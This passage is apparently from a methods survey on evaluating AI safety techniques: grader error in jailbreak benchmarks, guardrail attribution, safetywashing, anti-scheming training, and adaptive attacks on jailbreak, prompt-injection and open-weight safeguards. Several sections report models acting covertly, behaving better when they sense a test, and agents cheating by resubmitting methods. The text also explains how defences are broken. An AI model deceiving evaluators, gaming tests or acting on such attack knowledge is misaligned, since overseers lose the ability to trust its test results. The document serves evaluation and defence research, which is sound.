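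The paper's description of the ratings suggests that people considered only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful, though its counts and percentages conflict. Such a large share of false alarms is worrying in itself. Repeated attempts explain part of it. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts will record about ten "successes" against a model that never gives a harmful answer. The paper found that Best-of-N, an attack that tries a request up to 10,000 times, benefited disproportionately from such errors.

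Testers can also rerun a grader to see whether it gives the same verdict twice. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports such an audit from a public demo in February 2025, in which people tried to make a guarded model answer eight forbidden questions. Anthropic's model Claude graded each submission by comparing it with an answer from a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Most of the affected participants ran the grader again. Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, fixed the errors and regraded the submissions of two participants who had fallen one question short.

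A figure of 0.26% is reassuring for an average over thousands of submissions, but less so for a claim about universal jailbreaks, which a single participant can refute. When the grader refuses to grade a submission, the attacker also doesn't get a pass, so leaving these errors uncorrected makes the filter look stronger. The post doesn't report how often the grader agreed with human experts, so the grader could be consistent without being accurate.

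### How a 90% reduction comes to look like 23%

Suppose a filter cuts harmful answers from 2% to 0.2%, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 answers without the filter, 20 are harmful. The grader flags 18 of those and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so the reported harm rate is 6.7%. With the filter, 2 answers are harmful. The grader flags about 2 harmful answers and 50 of the 998 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 5.2%. The reported rate falls by 23%, although the filter removed 90% of the harmful answers.

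The false alarms also add noise. With them, the sample-size formula gives about 3,700 prompts per arm, up from about 520 with a perfect grader. A team that used 520 would have only about an 18% chance of detecting the filter's effect and might well reject a highly effective technique.

Nearly all the error comes from the grader's imperfect specificity. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would increase the reported reduction only from 23% to 25%, while raising its specificity to 99% would increase it to 58%. Developers who worry about missing harmful answers tend to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. That makes sense when a grader screens answers for human review, but not when it measures a small harm rate.

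One remedy is to have people read every answer the grader flags. If they dismiss all the false alarms, the rates become 1.8% and 0.18%, the reduction is 90% again, and the test needs only about 580 prompts per arm. They would have to read only about 70 answers in total. They should also read a random sample of the answers the grader passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

### Correcting the rate

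When people can't check every flagged answer, testers can correct the reported rate mathematically. Flagged answers are either harmful answers that the grader caught or harmless ones that it got wrong, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

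Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. In the example, (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 gives 2% and (0.0517 − 0.05)/0.85 gives 0.2%, which are the true rates. Without the correction, this grader overstates the rate of harm when the true rate is below a third and understates it when the true rate is above a third.

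The correction doesn't restore the lost statistical power. It divides both the difference between the arms and its standard error by 0.85, so the test still needs about 3,700 prompts per arm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues more generally that relabelling or reformatting results cannot increase the evidence in them.

The correction also needs accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, which testers must estimate from human-labelled answers. This is a serious problem when harm is rare. If the testers thought the specificity was 94% when it was really 95%, the corrected rate with the filter would be an impossible −1%. If they thought it was 96%, the corrected rate would be 1.4%, seven times the true rate. Labelling 500 harmless answers gives an estimate of specificity that is accurate only to within about 1.9 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues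 give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Their formula implies that when harm is rare, nearly all the labelling effort should go into harmless answers, because errors on those affect the result most.

The difference between the two arms' rates is much easier to estimate than either rate. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the false-alarm term and leaves the observed difference divided by 0.85, which is 1.8 percentage points. Using 94% or 96% for the specificity barely changes this result. A developer with a mediocre grader can therefore defend "cuts harm by 1.8 percentage points" far more easily than "cuts harm by 90%".

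The correction for grader error is less reliable when the grader is weak, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. The correction is undefined when J is 0, and small errors in its inputs cause large errors in the result when J is near 0.

### When the grader treats two systems differently

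Even the difference between the arms is reliable only if the grader makes errors at the same rate in both, and a filter can easily change those rates. For example, a filter might block no harmful answers but many harmless ones that mention dangerous chemicals, which the grader tends to flag by mistake. Blocked messages are easy to grade, so specificity rises from 95% to 97%. The true harm rate stays at 2%, but the reported rate falls from 6.7% to 4.7%. This 29% reduction is larger than the one reported for the excellent filter.

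*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a similar example with two models that both actually give harmful answers to half of all attacks. A grader is right 80% of the time on each model, yet it reports attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't make two rates comparable. Real graders' errors also vary between models. The paper cites a study whose graders often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake with other models.

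The correction can favour the wrong model when the grader's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on ordinary exam questions. On biology, one grader had a Youden's J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models, which saves labelling, produced a confident estimate in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting both values with their uncertainty. An alternative correction called PPI++ bases its estimate on human labels for a sample of each system's answers and uses the grader only to refine it. PPI++ performed much better in Fiedler's simulations, but it requires separate labels for each system. If 0.2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 500 would contain about one harmful answer, so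 rare harms remain hard to measure even with human labels.

Even when grading is accurate, two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls this requirement conceptual coherence and describes a published study that did not meet it. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it gave its own attack 392 attempts at each request and the rival only one attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In the paper's own test, one model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of unmodified requests when each was sent 50 times. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, though with a different grader. A developer could make a new filter look better than an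 old one by allowing attackers fewer attempts against it.

### How MLCommons grades responses

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows these problems in a large, carefully documented test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreaks.

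The automated grader checks for a refusal and decodes the answer if it is encoded. It then gives two scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and Enablement measures whether it provides practical help. In nine of the eleven hazard categories, a 2 on either score makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns fraud and then explains how to commit it would score 0 for Legitimization and 2 for Enablement, and one that praises an assault without giving instructions would score 2 and 0. Both are violations, although StrongREJECT would score the second low as a jailbreak. In the other two categories, privacy and sexual content, only Enablement counts.

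MLCommons checked the grader against 859 human-labelled answers. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed well on whether each was a violation (0.88), but less well on Legitimization (0.54) and Enablement (0.63). The rest had one labeller each. The grader missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. MLCommons says both rates are above its target, and that it deliberately favoured false alarms over misses.

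The benchmark's main result is that violations rose from 11.08% of answers without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. These figures are inconsistent with the grader's measured error rates. A grader that wrongly flags 37.9% of acceptable answers should flag about that share even if there are no violations, and the standard correction gives impossible violation rates of −59% and −42%. So the grader must have had a much lower false-alarm rate in the benchmark than on the labelled answers, which came from only 15 original requests. If it flags violations more often than acceptable answers, its false-alarm rate in the benchmark can't have exceeded about 11% without jailbreaks or 19% with them.

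The false-alarm rate could therefore differ considerably between the two conditions. A rise from 5% to 12%, for example, would by itself explain most of the reported increase. MLCommons warns that grader error may vary between conditions, and lists this as one possible reason why three of the models seemed safer under attack than without it. The overall increase is thus weak evidence of how much jailbreaks reduce these models' safety. MLCommons deserves credit for publishing the error rates, because without them no outsider could have noticed the problem. It also withheld each model's results by hazard category because it couldn't yet give proper margins of error.

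MLCommons bases each model's overall grade on the model's violation rate divided by that of a reference model, partly to offset errors common to all models. But division doesn't remove false alarms. With the 90%/95% grader from the filter example, a model with a true violation rate of 0.2% would get a ratio of 0.77 against a reference with a true rate of 2%. MLCommons awards "Very Good" for a ratio of 0.5 or less and "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5, so both models would receive "Good" even though the reference produces violations ten times as often.

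### What to keep for regrading

When graders improve or people change their minds about what counts as harm, a test remains useful only if someone can regrade the old answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that errors in attack success rates are often impossible to fix afterwards without very detailed logs. The researchers had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough.

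| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The original request, the exact input sent and the full output before decoding | Running a different grader on the same answers |
| Every attempt in order, including the failures | Recalculating the score for one attempt or a hundred |
| The system's version, settings and safeguards, with the date | Telling a change in the system from a change in the grader |
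| The grader's version, instructions and pass mark, with its separate scores and refusals to grade | Reproducing each decision or moving the pass mark |
| Each person's label, and how the testers chose which answers to label | Estimating sensitivity and specificity for each system |

Testers can't publish all of this, since the records may contain working jailbreaks and dangerous answers. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and error rates but shares the attack prompts and the grader's exact configuration only with authorised reviewers, partly so that developers can't tune their models to the grader. Any tester could safely publish, for each system and each attack, how many answers the grader flagged, how many of the flagged answers people checked, and how many they confirmed.

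## Showing that the technique caused the result

A large test with an accurate grader can show that a filtered chatbot gives few harmful answers, but not that the filter is the reason. A sceptic can raise four objections, each of which needs its own control: that the model would have refused anyway, that only one part of the technique matters, that a simpler method would have done as well, and that the developers fitted the technique to the test.

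### Comparators, and a guardrail's share of the credit

A sceptic may suspect that the model would have refused anyway, so testers need to compare it with a version that lacks the technique. Ideally, the two versions differ only in the technique, and testers run both on the same inputs in the same week with the same grader. Any extra training can change a model's behaviour, so a training method needs a stricter comparison, such as with a copy of the model trained for equally long on something unrelated.

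Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails, filters that check each request and, if it looks unsafe, return a fixed refusal instead of passing it to the model. Because the refusal text is fixed, testers can count the guardrail's refusals exactly and separately from the model's own. Papers usually publish only the combined total. Zhang and colleagues kept the guardrail, the two models, the harmful requests and the grader the same, and varied what the guardrail could read.

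| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail, out of 100 | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% result can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. But evaluators can produce it by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that the records of one widely used benchmark list the plain and disguised requests side by side, with no label to tell them apart. They found no other published result that this mistake had inflated.

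Only a comparison of results with and without the guardrail can measure its effect, because its share of the refusals includes requests that would have failed anyway. With one model and one kind of disguise, attackers got harmful answers to 57 of 100 requests without the guardrail and 48 with it. The guardrail blocked 28 requests but prevented only about 9 harmful answers. Across four such comparisons, it cut attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points. When it read the plain requests instead of the disguised ones, it cut attack success by 38 to 59 points.

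Another defence, ECSO, checks a model's answer when a request comes with an image, and sometimes rewrites it. On one Google model, it appeared to cut attack success by 63 percentage points when it received the plain requests, but the cut was only 3 points, and not statistically significant, when it received the disguised ones. Some defences remained effective after the correction. One that rewords requests before the model answers them cut one attack's success from 57% to 2% or 3% with either version of the requests.

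When a model already refuses most harmful requests, a useless guardrail can look nearly as effective as a working one. In a test with 100 harmful requests sent as images, one system refused all 100 with a guardrail that reads images and 91 with a guardrail that reads only text, but the text guardrail blocked none of them. A model that refused less often gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests with no guardrail, about the same with either of two text guardrails, and 2% with the guardrail that reads images.

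### Ablations

A sceptic may accept that a technique works and still doubt the developers' explanation of why. An ablation tests the explanation by removing or changing one part of the technique at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of ECSO caused its inflated results. Three of its steps use the text of the request: one judges whether the first answer is harmful, one describes the image, and one writes a new answer. The researchers gave the plain request, instead of the disguised one, to one step at a time. They had predicted that the harm check would explain the inflated results, but giving it the plain request made no significant difference in any of four tests. Giving the plain request only to the step that writes the new answer cut attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two tests where the full effect was large. The improvement came from answering the plain request, not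 from detecting attacks better, so the test no longer measured resistance to the attack.

Ablations can also mislead when parts duplicate each other. Suppose a chatbot has two filters that catch the same 18 of 20 harmful answers. Removing both lets all 20 through, but removing only one changes nothing, so a careless reader would conclude that neither matters. Testers should therefore also test each part without the others.

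### Scores that rise with general ability

Developers often compare a new model with their previous one, which changes everything at once, including how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. To find out which safety tests allow it, they took these steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put the scores on a common scale.
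2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and it became each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

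In the results below, a higher score on the safety test always means a safer model.

| Test | What researchers used it to study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models that outperform people | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
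| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked the models' capability. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. On some tests, more capable models did worse.

The choice of formula alone can cause the problem. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always claims 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome and are meant to be better when lower, are 0.24 and 0.09. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of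 calibration error alone.

A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability across models can still be valid for comparing techniques on a single model. The Brier score, for example, is a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods this way. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to such comparisons once a test became popular, and recommended reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability. Two years later, Ulurmak and Kurban were still calling for developers to report capability and safety separately. They found no protocol that covered several aspects of safety and that developers applied consistently to the leading models.

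### Rival methods and held-out tests

A complicated filter may beat no filter and still do no better than a one-line instruction to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers answer that objection by testing simple rivals, and they have to put as much effort into tuning the rivals as their own method. (Too little tuning can also sink a sound technique.)

Equal effort matters partly because trying more versions of a method gives it more chances at a lucky score. Suppose a team tries 150 versions of its method, all of which would score 50% in the long run, and tests each once on 200 questions. The best version will score about 59% on average. A rival that is just as good but gets only one try will average 50% and seem much worse.

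The best-known comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is between AI agents and human safety researchers. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

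But the human researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that the 28 human researchers may not represent the strongest in the field. They also excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, including 26 that an agent had resubmitted unchanged in the hope of a better score by chance.

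The study is much stronger evidence on whether the fixes were real. Agents that optimise test scores might find methods that work only on those tests, so Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests of the same behaviour. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed, so going from 60% to 80% counts as half. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the score on any test fails to improve.

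They also held out a test that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the original model on it for all ten behaviours. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were no longer a clean test of the chosen ones. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new situations and talks to the model being tested. The researchers had not used Petri's results to select these methods, which still did better than the original models on almost every behaviour.

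To see whether several tests were necessary, the researchers let agents optimise for a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so it made the model worse on the first. Single tests of jailbreaks also rewarded models for refusing everything. On one, the methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

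The checks for side effects were less sensitive. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. All ten chosen methods passed, even though instruction-following fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. With about 200 questions, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that it rules out a collapse. Another weakness is that Claude models did the research, conducted the audits and graded them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's own safety tests, warns that agreement among models from one family may reflect shared assumptions.

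### Training models not to scheme

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. Techniques meant to stop it are unusually hard to test, because a model that has stopped scheming and a model that has learned to hide it better can produce the same test results.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a study OpenAI ran with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained copies of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of written rules before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The researchers counted covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the study, explains that they compared the trained copies with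 the production versions of the same models.

The training used a narrow set of situations. The test used 26 evaluations with more than 180 situations, which different researchers had built independently for different purposes. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a separate test with conversations typical of real use, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods and says it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

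One possible reason is evaluation awareness. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the share of samples in which o3's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% after the training. For o4-mini, it rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Such a rise can also occur without anti-scheming training. In an experimental run that trained a model only for capability, the share rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

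The researchers edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models behaving well because they detected the test.

If the published rates at which o3 and o4-mini mentioned being tested come from the same tests as the covert actions, they limit how much of the fall in covert actions this stated awareness could explain. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of the 4.5% of samples where it mentioned being tested, stated awareness would explain only 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which its covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, or about two-thirds. Stated awareness therefore can't explain most of o3's improvement, but it could explain most of o4-mini's.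 The rates don't limit the possible effect of awareness that the models didn't state.

The effect also has to last through later training. After further capability training, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. Apollo concluded that the method as studied would not be enough for future models.

### Evaluation awareness in later models

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure evaluation awareness. Testers can count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, which misses any awareness it doesn't express. Or they can ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones, which measures an ability the model may not use. A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results less if it is just as suspicious during ordinary work, because it will behave the same way in both.

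System cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tests, now regularly cover evaluation awareness. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which its output didn't always mention. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

Anthropic has also tried intervening inside a model to suppress its awareness of being tested. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that, in tests of that model, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had little effect on others. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or that asking "is this a test?" might be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

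A perfect score can be hard to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one test, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while its latest model, Astra, never did. Because these are two different models, the drop can't be credited to any particular safety technique. The critical post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* discusses a test in which Astra never tried to take a planted shortcut, and points out that Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the cases. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

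*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That may have been too cautious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But the o3 experiment found a clear effect, so testers probably need to check each model and each test separately.

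A developer can also treat a model's increased awareness of being tested as a side effect and set a limit on it. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased this awareness, as they did methods that increased over-refusal. But if the limit applies to what the model says about being tested, it may favour methods that merely teach the model to stop mentioning the test.

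## Testing against attackers who know the defence

Sending the same requests with the filter on and off shows how the filter affects those requests, but not how it would handle new requests that people write to get around it.

A static test uses a fixed set of inputs chosen without reference to the technique under test, such as a public list of last year's jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. Suppose the chemistry filter blocks all 3,000 jailbreaks on a public list. The rule of three then puts its failure rate below 0.1%, but only for inputs like those on the list. Attackers try an input, see whether it works and change it, rather than picking from the list at random, so what matters to them is whether any working input exists and how hard it is to find. A filter that fails on one message in a million can still be easy to defeat if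 its failures follow a pattern that a person can learn. The developers may also have trained the filter on the same list, in which case a perfect score shows little more than that the filter memorised it.

Computer security has a rule, published by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Ciphers can meet this standard because their security depends on a secret key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. An AI company can't redesign its safety filter every time an employee leaves or a patient user works out which messages get blocked. Its testers should therefore assume that the attacker knows the design, though the rule doesn't require the company to publish it.

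### What happened to image classifiers

Researchers learned much of this from image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Many groups proposed defences against them, but most of their tests were too weak.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Standard attacks use the gradient, which shows how each small change to a picture would affect the classifier's answer. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless but left the classifier's mistakes in place. The standard attacks failed, so these defences looked strong until someone designed attacks that took the flaw into account.

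*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned such failures into a checklist, with each item included because it would have exposed the flaw in some defence that later broke. The paper calls the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, a warning that is easy to ignore. Another checklist consists of five warning signs of useless gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complained of a trend of treating a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs, although the signs don't cover every case.

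By 2020 many designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these tests could miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the designers of all 13 had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Designers also have a reason to stop testing early, because they want their own defence to succeed.

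When an attack on a classifier fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack is too weak to find one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in the defence and checking whether the attack finds them. If it misses the planted examples, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that none exist. This is a rough check on *q*₁ in Kaur's formula, the chance that a test procedure exposes an unsafe system.

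Evaluators continued to make mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. In the original evaluation, a 100-step attack had done worse than a one-step attack, which was a clear warning sign. The evaluation also listed an established rival defence as having 30% accuracy under attack, when the true figure was above 90%.

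That rival was a form of adversarial training, which came through these years with its reputation mostly intact. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's settings θ to reduce its average error *L* on pictures *x* with correct labels *y*. Adversarial training instead looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

For each picture, the training program searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that causes the most error in the current classifier. It then adjusts the classifier to handle that change and searches again. The attack adapts to the defence thousands of times before anyone outside tests it. The method doesn't depend on hiding anything, and its claim is modest, since it covers only changes up to size ε. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, only this kind of adversarial training has been shown to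 give meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. (Text has no equally obvious ε. Changing one word can leave a request as it was or reverse its meaning.)

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* is mainly about language models. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released it as a preprint in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They argue that researchers forgot what they had learned from image classifiers when they turned to chatbots. Most tests of new defences reused old lists of attacks, or ran general-purpose attack programs on small budgets without adjusting them to the defence.

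The team chose 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Kind of defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
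|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions that keep the model to its task or tell it to refuse | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Trains the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors (4) | Flags suspicious messages with a separate model | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Secret checks (2) | Runs a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | One failed in every case; the other let through 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

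Two of the prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of static attacks, and one of the trained models had let through 2%. The trained models' developers prepared examples of attacks and trained against those. Unlike in adversarial training, they did not search for new attacks as the model changed, and the models did badly against anything else.

For the defence in the last row of the table, keeping the design secret lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, but attackers who knew nothing about the defence still succeeded three times out of four.

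The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who between them broke every defence they were given. On a selected set of scenarios, people succeeded in 100% and an automated attack in 69%. The 100% is less surprising given how many people were trying, because it counts a scenario as broken if anybody broke it. But this collective figure is probably the right one for a company with a public website, which is exposed to all potential attackers at once.

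Two features of the tests give some reason to discount the headline result. Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates aren't comparable between defences, because they used the test from each defence's original paper. The automated attack on the detectors could also see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. This matters less because the human participants succeeded with only limited feedback. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

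Some of the 12 defences may still be useful. The researchers say that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers and are worth having as one layer among several. They are harsher about the prompting defences, because the same types of attack succeeded with or without them.

They advise designers to spend some time trying to break the defence by hand, since nobody is better placed to know its weaknesses. Academic groups should publish their code and make the defence easy for others to try. Companies should tell their human red teams exactly which safeguards are in place. Automated attacks are worth running, but a defence that survives them has met only a minimum requirement. Designers shouldn't tune a defence to beat those particular attacks, because that turns them into one more static test. No experiment can prove a defence robust, so the best a designer can report is that capable people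 tried very hard to break it and failed.

### One turn against fifteen

Attackers can also adapt during a conversation. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this with 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacking model sees the defender's earlier responses and can change its approach, while the defender treats each message as new. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeed if only the attacker's first message counts, compared with between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds.

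Part of that rise comes from having 15 tries instead of one. With a 1% chance per try, 15 independent tries would succeed 14% of the time without any adaptation. If the first-round rate is much lower than 1%, repetition explains very little of the rise. A fairer comparison for isolating the effect of adaptation would be an attacker that gets 15 tries but never sees the responses. The distinction hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to deploy, because real attackers can both retry and adapt.

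Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single automated attacker can miss more than half of the known weaknesses. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. An attacker who knew this would choose that scenario when targeting Opus, so the overall rate understates the risk from informed attackers.

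### When the attacker can retrain the model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter what goes in and out, watch for repeated attempts to misuse it and close accounts. It loses these options if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it without filters and fine-tune it (train it further) on data of their choice, so the only safeguards left are those in the weights. Evaluators test whether such a safeguard is durable by fine-tuning the model and checking whether the forbidden ability comes back.

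*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method called TAR, meant to remove knowledge useful for weapons and keep it from returning. The paper described TAR as the first method to hold up under the rigorous red-teaming it considered. The tests used 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning, some as long as 5,000 training steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested the published model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They used the biosecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. In the original paper, two of three retraining attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The original results were within the range they saw, but for every attack the best of the five runs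 scored above 60%, close to the model's score before it had any safeguard. An attacker needs only one successful run. A second defence, RepNoise, had much the same problem.

TAR also had serious side effects. An early version scored near guessing level when Qi and colleagues used the standard question format, but above 45% in the format the model normally uses for chat. The developers released a new version without this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

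A model might resist retraining better if it had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates the filtering's effect well. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text, more than ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after the main training could withstand.

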